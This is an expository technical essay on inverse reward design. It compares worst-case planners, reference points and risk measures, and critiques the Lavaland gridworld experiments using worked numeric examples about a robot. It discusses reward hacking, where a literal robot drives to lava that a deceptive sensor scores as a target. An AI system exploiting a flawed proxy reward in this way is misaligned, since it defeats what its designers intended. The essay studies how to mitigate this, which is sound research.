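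Suppose a direct route crosses one cell of terrain X and one of terrain Y, neither of which appeared in training. One of the two candidates in the sample gives X a weight of −6 and Y a weight of 4, and the other swaps these weights. A detour has a reward of −5. Both routes reach the target, so its value doesn't affect the comparison.

| | X cell | Y cell | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
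| First candidate | −6 | 4 | −2 | −5 |
| Second candidate | 4 | −6 | −2 | −5 |
| Per-step minimum | −6 | −6 | −12 | −5 |

The direct route returns −2 whichever candidate is true, so the trajectory-wide minimum is −2 and Rob crosses. The per-step minimums sum to −12, so Rob takes the detour and loses 5 to avoid a loss of 12 that is impossible under either candidate. A sum of minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the sums, so the per-step version is at least as pessimistic.

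A closely related problem arises in planning with uncertain transition probabilities. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, note that most earlier methods assume the worst case for each state separately, which can make the solutions highly conservative. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) represents uncertainty with samples, each a complete decision process. This preserves the dependencies between uncertain quantities, just as the trajectory-wide minimum preserves the fact that X and Y cannot both be bad.

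The per-step minimum worked better than the trajectory-wide minimum in the Lavaland experiments, although the trajectory-wide minimum seems more sensible if there is one true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because they had only a sample of the posterior. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each is independently disastrous with probability 0.2. A single draw makes all three disastrous with probability 0.008, so 50 draws have only a one-in-three chance of including such a case. The per-step minimum needs only one bad draw for each terrain, and these can be different draws. A sample of 50 will almost certainly include them, so the extra pessimism of the per-step minimum can make up for a sample that is too small.

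The per-step minimum is also easier to plan with. Rob can compute the lowest reward for each cell in advance and treat the results as a fixed reward function, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Liampas (2023) used it this way in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, for a robot that keeps asking questions about the reward after deployment. He also tried giving each state its average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

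Applied to each state separately, the variance rule has the same flaw as the per-step minimum. X and Y cells are each worth −6 or 4, so each has an average of −1 and a variance of 25. With a multiplier of 0.1, each cell scores −3.5 and the direct route scores −7, so Rob takes the detour. But the direct route's total is −2 under both candidates, so it has no variance.

With the trajectory-wide minimum, the best next step can depend on where Rob has already been. Suppose Rob reaches a Y cell and could go round it for a reward of −3. If he has already crossed an X cell, crossing Y brings his total to −2 for certain, while going round could bring it to −9. If he has crossed only familiar ground and his total is 0, crossing Y could bring it to −6, so going round is better because it brings the total to only −3. An ordinary planner that assigns one value to each cell cannot represent this dependence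 on Rob's path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer to a linear programming method that chooses the whole plan at once, and Grand-Clément confirms that such a method works whenever the number of candidate rewards is finite.

Grand-Clément adds that the best plan may have to be random. Suppose one route crosses only X and another only Y, with no other penalty. Each has a worst case of −6. If Rob tosses a coin to choose between them, his expected return is −1 under both candidates. This guarantee holds only on average over coin tosses, and Rob may still lose 6 on any single trip. Grand-Clément also notes that in a field such as healthcare, it may be hard to explain why a random number generator made part of the decision.

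### Why the worst case needs a reference point

A plan's lowest return depends on the zero point of each candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 100 under one candidate and worse by 1 under the other. These differences are the only information the candidates provide about the choice, and they don't determine which action should count as zero.

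| Action set to zero | Returns of action 1 | Returns of action 2 | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 | 100 or −1 | 0 or 0 | Action 2 |
| Action 1 | 0 or 0 | −100 or 1 | Action 1 |

When action 2's reward is set to zero, action 1 has a worst case of −1, so the robot chooses action 2; when action 1's reward is set to zero instead, action 2 has a worst case of −100, so the robot chooses action 1. The action set to zero acts as a default, and the robot departs from it only for a plan that is better under every candidate reward function in the sample.

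The choice of zero point for returns can change the plan on the deployment map. The returns in the map's table assume that a plan with no features is worth 0. Suppose Rob instead measures returns relative to the short route. The short route is then worth 0 under every candidate, while the detour is worth 14 if the lava weight is −20 but −16 if it is 10. The detour's worst case of −16 is below the short route's 0, so the worst-case planner drives across the lava.

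Even the way features are coded can affect the choice of zero. A sensor that always counts two extra lava cells doesn't change the posterior, but it adds twice a candidate's lava weight to every return computed under that candidate. This amount differs between candidates, so the sensor could change Rob's route.

To deal with this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a number cᵢ from every return under candidate i, so that the trajectory-wide version becomes

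ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ]

For the per-step minimum, the subtraction takes place at each step, by shifting the features of every cell.

A robot that maximises expected return doesn't need a reference point. Subtracting a reference value cᵢ from the return under each candidate reward i lowers every route's average by the same amount, Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ is the candidate's posterior probability, so the ranking stays the same. This holds even if cᵢ is the best return available under candidate i, in which case the result is the negative of the regret. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the fact that the policy that is best for the posterior mean therefore also has the lowest expected regret.

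### Three choices of reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One was the robot's initial state, whose features all become zero. Standing still is then worth 0 under every candidate, and the robot tends to stay there when the estimates vary widely. If a wall blocked the detour on the deployment map, Rob would compare −4 for crossing the lava with 0 for staying, and would stay. Staying put is a reasonable fallback for a robot that can stop safely, but not for an aircraft in flight.

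The second choice is the training feature counts φ̄(w̃) from the designer model, which give cᵢ = wᵢ · φ̄(w̃). A trajectory with the same counts is worth 0 under every candidate, so the robot falls back on trying to reproduce the mix of features it would have had in training.

The difference matters when Rob is unsure about something that every training route had in common. Suppose every route on the training map reached the target, so Rob never learned whether the target was worth 5 or 20. On a new map, the only route crosses ten dirt cells. Going to the target returns −5 or 10, and staying returns 0. With the initial state as reference, Rob stays.

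In training, Alice's proxy led Rob over six dirt cells to the target. That trip is worth −1 if the target is worth 5, and 14 if it is worth 20. Relative to these training values, going to the target is worth −4 in both cases, because the trip crosses four more dirt cells than in training. Staying is worth 1 if the target is worth 5, and −14 if it is worth 20. Staying now has the lower worst case, so Rob goes to the target.

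Brown and colleagues found a similar effect when learning from a demonstration. In their gridworld, white and red cells carried unknown penalties, and the demonstrator had visited only white cells. A robust policy based on the plain returns took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a high penalty too. When they subtracted the demonstration's return under each candidate, the most cautious policy avoided red cells altogether. Both policies maximised the average over the worst 5 percent of candidates rather than the minimum, but the reference point works the same way.

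The last choice compares each trajectory with all the others. It sets

cᵢ = log Σ_ξ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ))

where the sum runs over the available trajectories. This is the logarithm of the normaliser in the maximum entropy model. Subtracting it turns a return into the logarithm of the trajectory's probability under that model. The planner then chooses the trajectory whose lowest probability under any candidate is highest.

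With this reference, the robot looks for behaviour that compares tolerably well with the alternatives under every candidate, and it has no fixed default. Since the highest return dominates a sum of exponentials, cᵢ is usually close to the best return available if candidate i is true. Missing a good outcome therefore counts in much the same way as running into a bad one, as in later regret-based methods.

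If the short route and the detour are the only trajectories on the deployment map, cᵢ is about 10 when lava is worth −20 and about 26 when it is worth 10. The short route falls 14 below cᵢ in the first case, and the detour falls 16 below it in the second. Rob crosses the lava because the short route has the smaller worst-case shortfall. The table gives the worst-case values for both maps.

| Reference point | Short route over lava | Detour | Choice | Go to the target of unknown value | Stay | Choice |
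|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −4 | 10 | Detour | −5 | 0 | Stay |
| Training feature counts | −18 | −4 | Detour | −4 | −14 | Go |
| Log normaliser | −14 | −16 | Short route | −5 | −10 | Go |

In these two examples, only the training feature counts lead Rob both to avoid the lava and to go to the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that these counts did best in their comparison, but they expected the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. A reference taken from training is useful if the new environment still allows similar behaviour, but much less so if, say, Rob learned on open ground and now works in a building full of stairs.

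The log normaliser result also shows that the robot avoids unfamiliar terrain because the method combines worst-case planning with a default that doesn't involve that terrain. Worst-case planning alone wouldn't ensure this, because the robot could equally count missing something valuable there as a loss.

### Why the weights need a common scale

Grand-Clément notes that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to each reward, does not change which policies are optimal in an ordinary decision process. When a planner compares returns across several reward functions, however, both the scale of the rewards and the position of zero matter.

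Suppose two candidates, equally likely, agree that staying put is worth 0 but disagree about plans P and Q. Then divide every weight of the first candidate by ten:

| | P, first candidate | P, second candidate | Q, first candidate | Q, second candidate | Best average | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | P | Q |
| First candidate divided by ten | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | Q | P |

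In both rows, the first candidate ranks P higher and the second ranks Q higher, yet both planners change their choice. After the division, the first candidate hardly affects the average, but both of the lowest returns come from it, so it determines the worst case. If the plans had led to losses, the candidate with the larger numbers would have determined the worst case instead. A robot that maximises expected return needs the candidates to share a scale, but not a zero point.

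The inference only partly determines the scale. Because larger weights act like a larger β, the proxy gives some evidence about the size of the weights that affected the choice of route in training, but none about the others. The five candidates on the deployment map share a scale because each assigns −1 to a dirt cell and 20 to the target.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) fixes both the zero and the scale by definition. Its planner considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations that a known reference policy visits. The candidates must also share the same mean and standard deviation in those situations. The shared mean sets the zero at the reference policy's average reward, and the shared standard deviation sets the scale. The particular values don't affect which policy is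 best, so Liu and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

This would undo the division by ten in the example, because dividing the first candidate's rewards by their standard deviation gives the same numbers whether or not they were first divided by ten. But the standard deviation measures only how much the reward varies where the reference policy goes. If that policy never meets lava, two candidates can have the same mean and standard deviation even though one gives lava a far larger penalty than the other. Liu and colleagues note that their constraints don't limit the reward for actions and states that the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

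On the deployment map, the lowest lava weight is −20, so Rob avoids the lava only if the detour has fewer than 24 dirt cells. If the weight had no lower limit, he would accept a detour of any length.

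## The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland, the gridworld in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first tested inverse reward design, reproduces the story of Alice and Rob. The robot moves north, south, east and west over dirt, grass and target cells, and at deployment it also encounters lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The researchers compared a robot that maximises the proxy with robots that infer a posterior from the proxy and plan for the worst case, and counted how often each drove into lava.

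### Maps, robots and measure

The researchers generated the maps at random. Their generator favoured maps on which neighbouring cells have the same terrain, so each terrain tends to form patches. It also penalised maps whose mix of terrain strayed from these shares, which leave out the target cells:

| | Dirt | Grass | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Deployment map | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5% |

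The ratio of dirt to grass is the same in both rows, so a deployment map is much like a training map with one cell in 20 replaced by lava.

The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell. If each cell independently had a 5 percent chance of being lava, a robot that ignored lava would enter it on about 40 percent of ten-cell routes (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64 percent of 20-cell routes. The rates for such a robot would be somewhat lower on real Lavaland maps, because lava in patches is easier to miss altogether.

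Three robots took part. One maximised the proxy as written, and will be called the literal robot here. The other two used inverse reward design, one with Sample-Z and one with MaxEnt-Z, the two approximations of the normalising constant. The experiment had four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observes in each cell | Source of the proxy | How lava appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator each for dirt, grass, target and lava | Random weights | The lava indicator switches on for the first time |
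| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Random weights | One sensor registers target, the other grass |
| Hidden terrain, raw observations | 50 numbers | Linear regression on the 50 numbers | An unfamiliar pattern of numbers |
| Hidden terrain, classifier | 50 numbers | Fixed weights on a classifier's output | The classifier calls it dirt, grass or target |

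### When the robot has terrain indicators

In the side-effects condition, which is the simplest, the robot has a feature for lava, but this feature is always zero on the training map, so the posterior for its weight is the same as the prior. The worst-case planner therefore treats a lava cell as though it had one of the lowest weights in the sample.

The reward-hacking condition has no lava feature and uses the two sensors described earlier, which always agree in training but disagree on lava. With the values from that example, a real target is worth 10 under every candidate reward, while a lava cell is worth 10, 3.5 or −3, depending on the candidate. Suppose that the lava lies beyond three dirt cells and the real target beyond eight, with each dirt cell worth −1. The literal robot calculates a total reward of 7 for the lava and 2 for the target, so it drives to the lava. A robot that uses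 the lowest value for each cell calculates −6 for the lava and 2 for the target, so it drives to the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these two conditions proofs of concept because a real robot would rarely have a ready-made feature for something its designer never thought of.

### When the terrain is hidden

In the other two conditions, the robot never receives the name of the terrain. It observes 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose average and spread depend on the terrain. Alice designs the proxy with dirt, grass and target in mind, and forgets that lava might exist. Her intended values are +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

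A dirt cell therefore adds to the return here, unlike in the earlier examples. This needn't make the robot delay reaching the target if it keeps collecting +1 for every step there, but the researchers don't say whether a run continues after the robot arrives.

In the raw-observation condition, the simulated designer fits a linear regression to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells. The proxy is the set of 50 weights that best reproduces the intended values of those examples. The weights can be applied to any list of 50 numbers, so they also assign a value to lava, but the examples included no lava to constrain that value.

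A version with four numbers instead of 50 shows why the posterior helps. Suppose an average dirt cell gives the observation (1, 0, 0, 0), grass (0, 1, 0, 0), target (0, 0, 1, 0) and lava (0.5, 0.5, 0, 2). The fourth number is near zero throughout training, so the examples say little about its weight. Three candidates that differ only in this weight assign the following values:

| Fourth weight | Dirt | Grass | Target | Lava |
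|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | −2.05 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.95 |

If the regression gives the fourth number a weight of about 0, the literal robot values lava at −0.05 and prefers it to grass. The three candidates lead to the same behaviour on the training map, so Rob has no reason to favour one over the others. The lowest value he finds for lava is −2.05, so he goes around it, even though he has no lava feature and never classifies the cell as something new.

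The example also shows why 50 features help. A linear reward has to match the true values of only four terrains, and 50 weights are plenty for that. The set of linear rewards that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot therefore almost certainly included a good approximation of the true one. Three colour values would not have been enough, because with only three weights, fixing the values of three terrains generally fixes the fourth.

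In the classifier condition, the designer trains a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns these labels weights of +0.1, −0.2 and +1. This is closer to Alice's perception system in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' opening story. The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels every lava cell as dirt, grass or target.

### Results

When the features were simple indicators of terrain, the robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the method "reliably" avoids side effects and reward hacking in these conditions, although for the hacking condition they report only that the robot goes to the deceptive cells less often. The results were essentially the same with hidden terrain and raw observations. Every robot did much worse with the classifier, though inverse reward design still helped.

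The published rates appear only in a bar chart without printed numbers, so any values read from it are approximate. The vertical axis is marked up to 0.4 for the indicator conditions and up to 0.8 for hidden terrain, so the highest rate was probably below one half with indicators and considerably higher with the classifier. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z worked better.

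"Inverse Reward Design" gives two reasons why the classifier condition is harder. One concerns the literal robot. A linear proxy on raw observations tends to give all lava cells similar values, because they share the same average observation. If that value is low, the whole map is safe. A classifier can instead label one lava cell as grass and the next as target, and a single cell with the full value of a target may be enough to attract the robot. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier labels each one independently and uniformly at random from three classes, the probability that at least one is labeled as target is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent.

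The other reason is that the inference is harder when the proxy acts on labels. Rob's candidates are linear in the 50 raw numbers, but the labels are not a linear function of those numbers. For example, if a classifier calls a cell dirt whenever its brightness is between 2 and 4, cells with a brightness of 2.1 and 3.9 have the same value under the proxy, but a linear reward that uses brightness must give them different values. The route that the proxy produces in training may therefore not be the best route under any candidate. Rob has to find linear rewards that roughly explain the route and work out how much those rewards could differ on lava. In the raw-observation condition, the proxy is itself a linear reward, so a good fit is much easier to find.

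This result matters most for practical use because many real systems pass observations through a classifier or another learned component before computing a reward, and the method's advantage was least secure in that setting. The researchers could have let Rob consider rewards defined on the labels instead, but then a lava cell labelled "target" would have looked exactly like a target under every candidate reward, and Rob would have had no uncertainty left to plan with.

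It is hard to judge how precise the rates are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't explain the error bars in their chart, either in the published text or in the caption, although one reviewer of the submitted draft asked what the bars meant. They also leave out the size of the maps, the number of runs, the value of β and the number of rewards they sampled. A large gap between the literal robot and the others is believable without these details, but a reader can't tell whether a small gap between two rates is due to chance.

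### How the researchers chose the planner

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared six planners, one for each combination of two kinds of minimum (per-step and trajectory-wide) and three reference points (the initial state, the training feature counts and the log normaliser). They tested them with the features of the side-effects condition and those of the reward-hacking condition.

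The choice of minimum made the biggest difference, and the per-step minimum was much more robust. The researchers' explanation is that a small sample may not contain a single reward function that assigns a low value to every terrain.

This explanation applies to Lavaland even though lava is the only new terrain there, because the inference also leaves enough doubt about the values of familiar terrain to cause trouble. Suppose a detour crosses ten dirt cells and a short cut crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell. Both reach the target, which has the same value under both sampled rewards and so doesn't affect the comparison.

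| | Detour | Short cut over lava |
|---|---|---|
| First sample: dirt −1, lava −14 | −10 | −18 |
| Second sample: dirt −2, lava 0 | −20 | −8 |
| Trajectory-wide minimum | −20 | −18 |
| Per-step minimum | −20 | −22 |

With the trajectory-wide minimum, Rob judges the detour by the sample with a low reward for dirt and the short cut by the one with a very low reward for lava. The short cut scores slightly higher, so he drives over the lava. A third sample with dirt at −2 and lava at −14 would lower the short cut's score to −22 and make him take the detour. The per-step minimum combines these two low values even if no single sample contains both.

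The training feature counts did best among the reference points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually lets the robot find a route much like those in training. Dirt and grass occur in the same ratio on both kinds of map, and lava is rare, which supports this explanation.

The same example suggests another way this reference can help. Suppose Rob's training trip crossed six dirt cells before the target. Relative to that trip, the detour is worth −4 under the first sample and −8 under the second, while the short cut is worth −12 and 4. The worst case is now −8 for the detour and −12 for the short cut, so Rob takes the detour even with the trajectory-wide minimum. Subtracting the training trip's reward removes much of the uncertainty about the reward for dirt, which both routes share, but leaves the uncertainty about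 lava.

The planner for the main experiment was chosen through a comparison on two of that experiment's four conditions. Because the main experiment was run separately, a planner that won the comparison by luck would not necessarily have kept its advantage. But the chosen planner may still suit Lavaland better than it suits other problems. The hidden-terrain conditions played no part in the choice, so they are a somewhat fairer test.

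Later work doesn't settle which planner is best either. In the gridworld that Liampas built for his own method, subtracting a small multiple of the variance from each cell's average reward worked better than taking the minimum reward across 10 or 100 samples at each step.

### What the lava rate leaves out

The experiments used no information about how bad lava is. The designer wrote the proxy without considering lava, the robots inferred the posterior from the proxy and the training map, and the researchers counted visits to lava without assigning a penalty to them. Every number in the chart would have been the same if the red cells had been a harmless new kind of paving.

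Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose this measure because they reasoned that a conservative robot should plan to avoid a type of cell that nobody has seen before, so entering one is a sign that the reward function has misled the robot. The measure fairly tests whether the robot detects the limits of its reward function, but not whether avoiding unfamiliar terrain is a good idea. The researchers acknowledge that the same robot would also avoid a pot of gold.

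A robot could also achieve a lava rate of zero by never moving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how often the robots reached the target or what return they earned under the true reward. The example trajectories do reach the target, and a planner that compares routes with the training trip has an incentive to go there. But the lava rate alone doesn't distinguish a robot that takes a sensible detour from one that never reaches the target.

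Detours were probably short in any case. On a map of ten by ten cells, 5 percent lava means five cells, which cannot form a wall across it. Rob would seldom have had to choose between crossing lava and abandoning the target. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much reward Rob loses by being cautious. The loss would be much larger if unfamiliar terrain covered half of the map or blocked the only road.

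### A designer with no goal

In the story behind the side-effects condition, Alice writes a proxy that balances route length against time on the grass. In the experiment, however, the researchers drew the proxy for both indicator conditions uniformly at random. This shows that the robot's caution doesn't depend on one convenient proxy, but it also changes what the comparison with the literal robot means.

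Suppose the four weights in the side-effects condition are drawn independently from the same range. Lava then has the highest weight in a quarter of cases, and the literal robot heads for it. In another quarter, lava has the lowest weight, and the literal robot avoids it. Neither case resembles Alice's oversight, in which lava has a weight of zero because she never thought about it. The target also has the highest weight in only a quarter of cases.

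The two-sensor case is similar. A lava cell registers as target on one sensor and grass on the other, so the proxy scores it above the real target whenever the second sensor's weight for grass exceeds its weight for target. With independent random weights, this happens half the time. In those cases, the robot's mistake does not come from relying on a sensor that was reliable in training.

A random proxy also isn't based on any true reward, which violates the main assumption of the designer model. Rob's inferences about grass in these conditions can't be right or wrong, because there is no true reward for grass to compare them with. The indicator conditions therefore test whether Rob stays uncertain about lava, but not whether he learns the right things about familiar terrain.

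The hidden-terrain conditions are closer to Alice's situation because they use fixed reward values, with the target best and grass worst. According to reviews of the draft by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the researchers made this change because most random rewards are uninteresting when there are many features. But the designer in these conditions is a regression or a classifier, and it makes no mistakes about the terrain it knows. One reviewer asked for a test on a real problem with a reward written by a person. The researchers left studies with people to future work, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis later reported two. Those studies tested whether the inference could combine rewards that people had written for several environments, not whether a robot avoids lava.

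### Comparisons that are missing

Unlike the other robots, the literal robot neither infers a posterior nor plans for the worst case. Another reviewer noted that inverse reward design did better than the original reward when combined with a risk-averse planner. The experiment can't show how much the posterior and the planner each contributed. A robot that had the same posterior but maximised average return would have helped to separate their effects.

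Such a robot might have done better than the literal one. In the side-effects condition, the literal robot acts on a random lava weight, which may be very high. The inference discards that weight, because it had no effect in training, and returns to the prior. If the prior is centred on zero, the average lava weight is zero, so this robot would no longer treat lava as the best thing on the map. Part of the drop in the lava rate may therefore come from this correction rather than from caution.

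Another useful baseline would have been a novelty detector, a program that flags observations unlike those in training. The robot could avoid any cell it flags. With indicators, the robot would only need to avoid cells where the lava feature is on or the two sensors disagree. With raw observations, it could measure how far a cell's 50 numbers lie from the averages for known terrain. Because the score counts only visits to lava, such a rule might have done as well as inverse reward design, with no model of the designer and much less computation.

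The two methods should behave differently on terrain that appeared in training but never affected the choice of route. If the training map had a swamp in one corner, far from any sensible route, a novelty detector that had seen the whole map would accept swamp as normal. Rob, using inverse reward design, would know from Alice's proxy only that swamp isn't attractive enough to justify the trip, and would remain unsure whether it is harmless or deadly. Such terrain would be a good test for an advantage of inverse reward design, but Lavaland has none.

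The researchers also didn't compare their robots with one that has a penalty for side effects, although the idea was already available. But Lavaland might not have been a fair test of such a robot. Lava destroys Rob in the researchers' opening story, but they don't state whether it does so in the simulation. If the simulated robot can cross lava unharmed, crossing would have hardly any side effect to penalise, and a robot with such a penalty would probably drive straight through. A fair comparison would need maps with both kinds of hazard, such as an unfamiliar floor that the robot should avoid and a vase it could break.

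### Replication

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't link to any code, and the Lavaland results appear to have no published replication. The nearest later experiment is by Liampas, whose 12-by-12 gridworld also introduces new features over time. His robot learns from repeated questions to a simulated person instead of from a single proxy, so his results neither confirm nor contradict the original lava rates.

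Anyone rebuilding Lavaland from the published description would have to choose the map size, run length, prior, β and number of sampled rewards.

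## Risk measures between the average and the worst case

On the deployment map, averaging over the reward posterior sends Rob across the lava, and worst-case planning sends him round it. A risk measure turns a distribution of possible returns into a single number, which the planner then maximises. The average and the minimum are both risk measures, and many others lie between them. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) criticises both extremes. Passengers would not be reassured to hear that a self-driving car avoids crashes on average, and a car designed only to avoid crashes would never drive.

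Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the minimum because it was simple, and left a comparison of risk measures to future work. The deployment map is small enough to do that comparison by hand. The short route returns −4, 11, 16, 21 or 26, depending on which of five equally likely lava weights is correct, and the detour always returns 10. Because its return is certain, the detour scores 10 under every measure below except regret, so under those measures Rob takes the short route whenever it scores more than 10.

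### Variance penalty

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

score = E[R] − c · Var[R]

Here R is the return, E[R] is its mean over the candidate rewards, and Var[R] is the average squared distance from that mean. The short route has a mean return of 14. Its five returns differ from the mean by −18, −3, 2, 7 and 12, so the variance is (324 + 9 + 4 + 49 + 144) / 5 = 106. The route scores 14 − 106c, and Rob takes the detour once c exceeds 4/106, or about 0.038.

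The variance penalty applies to returns above the mean as well as below it. Suppose the best lava weight were 44 instead of 10, so that the short route could return 60 instead of 26. The mean rises to 20.8 and the variance to 454, so at c = 0.03 the score falls from 10.8 to 7.2. Rob now takes the detour instead of crossing the lava, even though the only change was that the best case improved.

The right value of c also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. At c = 0.03, the short route would then score 15.3 and the detour 20, so Rob would switch to the detour even though Alice's preferences were the same. If the penalty is instead a multiple of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, Rob takes the detour when the multiplier exceeds 0.39, whatever the units. With a large enough multiplier, though, raising the best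 return still lowers the score. A penalty on the semi-deviation, which counts only returns below the mean, avoids this. With a multiplier of 1, raising the best return from 26 to 60 raises the score from 5.8 to 8.7.

### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is a low quantile of the returns. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, define it in this way:

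VaR_α[R] = the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α

The level α is the fraction of outcomes in the bad tail. Brown and colleagues use the opposite convention, so their 0.95 corresponds to an α of 0.05.

The short route returns 11 or less with probability 0.4, so its VaR at α = 0.4 is 11, and Rob crosses. At α = 0.2 the VaR is −4, and he takes the detour. He crosses at any α above 0.2, so a small change in α can reverse the decision.

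At α = 0.4, the size of the worst loss has no effect, so Rob would cross even if the −4 were −4 million. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with costs. One plan costs 1, 2 or 3 and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, in each case with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At a level of 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the harmless plan and 1.99 for the ruinous one, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the ruinous plan.

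Leaving out the tail is reasonable when the evidence counts against the candidates in it. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) bounded how far a robot's policy could fall short of what a demonstrator wanted. They chose VaR because an absolute worst case is very sensitive to extreme rewards that the demonstrations make unlikely. Alice's proxy, however, provides no evidence about lava, so a weight of −20 is as probable as any other, and leaving it out discards a fifth of the posterior.

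A related rule fixes a threshold and minimises the probability of falling below it. Marthe and colleagues compare the two rules using the example of a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The farmer can ask how likely the yield is to be below 2 tons, or how large a yield to expect with 90 percent confidence. On the deployment map, the threshold rule chooses the detour when the threshold is 10, since only the short route can return less than 10. Raising the threshold to 12 changes the choice to the short route, which falls below 12 with probability 0.4, while the detour always does.

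### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of the distribution:

CVaR_α[R] = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ[R] dγ

The worst 60 percent of the short route's returns average (−4 + 11 + 16) / 3 = 7.7, so Rob takes the detour. The worst 80 percent average 11, so he takes the short route. The decision changes at about 73 percent.

Unlike VaR, CVaR depends on how bad the returns in the tail are. If the −4 were −40, the worst 80 percent would average 2 and Rob would take the detour. Returns outside the tail have no effect, so raising the 26 to 60 would not change the CVaR at this level. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR as its measure of market risk.

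Textbooks often describe CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR, but this can go wrong with a finite sample, which is how a reward posterior usually comes. Take the worst half of the short route's returns. The VaR is 16, and the returns at or below it average 7.7, but they make up 60 percent of the distribution. The correct calculation includes only half of the probability of the 16, and gives (0.2 × −4 + 0.2 × 11 + 0.1 × 16) / 0.5 = 6. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that works for any distribution:

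CVaR_α[R] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − R)] / α )

The number σ is a trial cut-off for the tail. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) point out that a planner with a finite sample only needs to try the returns in that sample as values of σ, because the expression is a series of straight lines that meet at those returns. For the worst half, setting σ to −4, 11, 16, 21 and 26 gives −4, 5, 6, 5 and 2. The highest is 6, as before.

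### Entropic risk

Entropic risk puts the returns through an exponential before averaging them:

score = −τ log E[exp(−R/τ)]

The scale τ sets how much loss the robot tolerates. The score approaches the mean as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks. Marthe and colleagues write the same formula with β = −1/τ.

At τ = 10, the exponentials of the short route's five returns are 1.49, 0.33, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.07. The return of −4 contributes two thirds of their sum, although its probability is one fifth. The route's score is 8.1, so Rob takes the detour. At τ = 20 the score is 11.1, and he takes the short route. He switches at about τ = 14.7.

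The score depends on every return and never falls when one improves, but raising an already high return soon has almost no effect. At τ = 10, raising the return of 26 to a million would increase the score only from 8.1 to 8.4. Rob would not cross the lava for a pot of gold of any size if the probability of its being there were one fifth.

Like the variance penalty, entropic risk depends on the units of reward. At τ = 20, doubling every reward gives the short route a score of 16.2 and the detour 20, so Rob switches to the detour. Marthe and colleagues say that normalising the rewards, as is common in decision processes, reduces this problem. Normalising is harder with a reward posterior, since the proxy only partly determines how large the candidates' weights should be.

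Entropic risk remains attractive mainly because it suits ordinary step-by-step planning. It also leads to a measure that doesn't depend on the units, called entropic value at risk (EVaR). EVaR is the highest value, over all τ, of the entropic score plus τ log α, and is never higher than CVaR at the same level. For the short route at α = 0.6, VaR is 16, CVaR is 7.7 and EVaR is 3.0.

### Minimax regret

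The measures so far use only the plan's own returns. Regret is the amount by which the plan's return falls short of another plan's under the same candidate reward. The minimax regret plan is the one whose largest shortfall is smallest, when each shortfall is measured against the best available plan for that candidate reward.

| Lava weight | −20 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
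| Regret of short route | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Regret of detour | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 16 |

Rob crosses the lava, as he did when the log normaliser was the reference point, because a missed gain counts as a loss. If the best lava weight were 7 instead of 10, the detour's largest regret would be 13 and Rob would take the detour. The decision therefore depends on both the best and the worst lava weights that Rob's designers allowed.

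Brown and Niekum compute a policy's regret under each reward sampled from the posterior, then use a high quantile of these values as a bound on the shortfall. The 80 percent quantile of regret is 0 for the short route and 11 for the detour, which favours crossing even more strongly. Because regret grows with the scale of the weights, they require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

### Coherence

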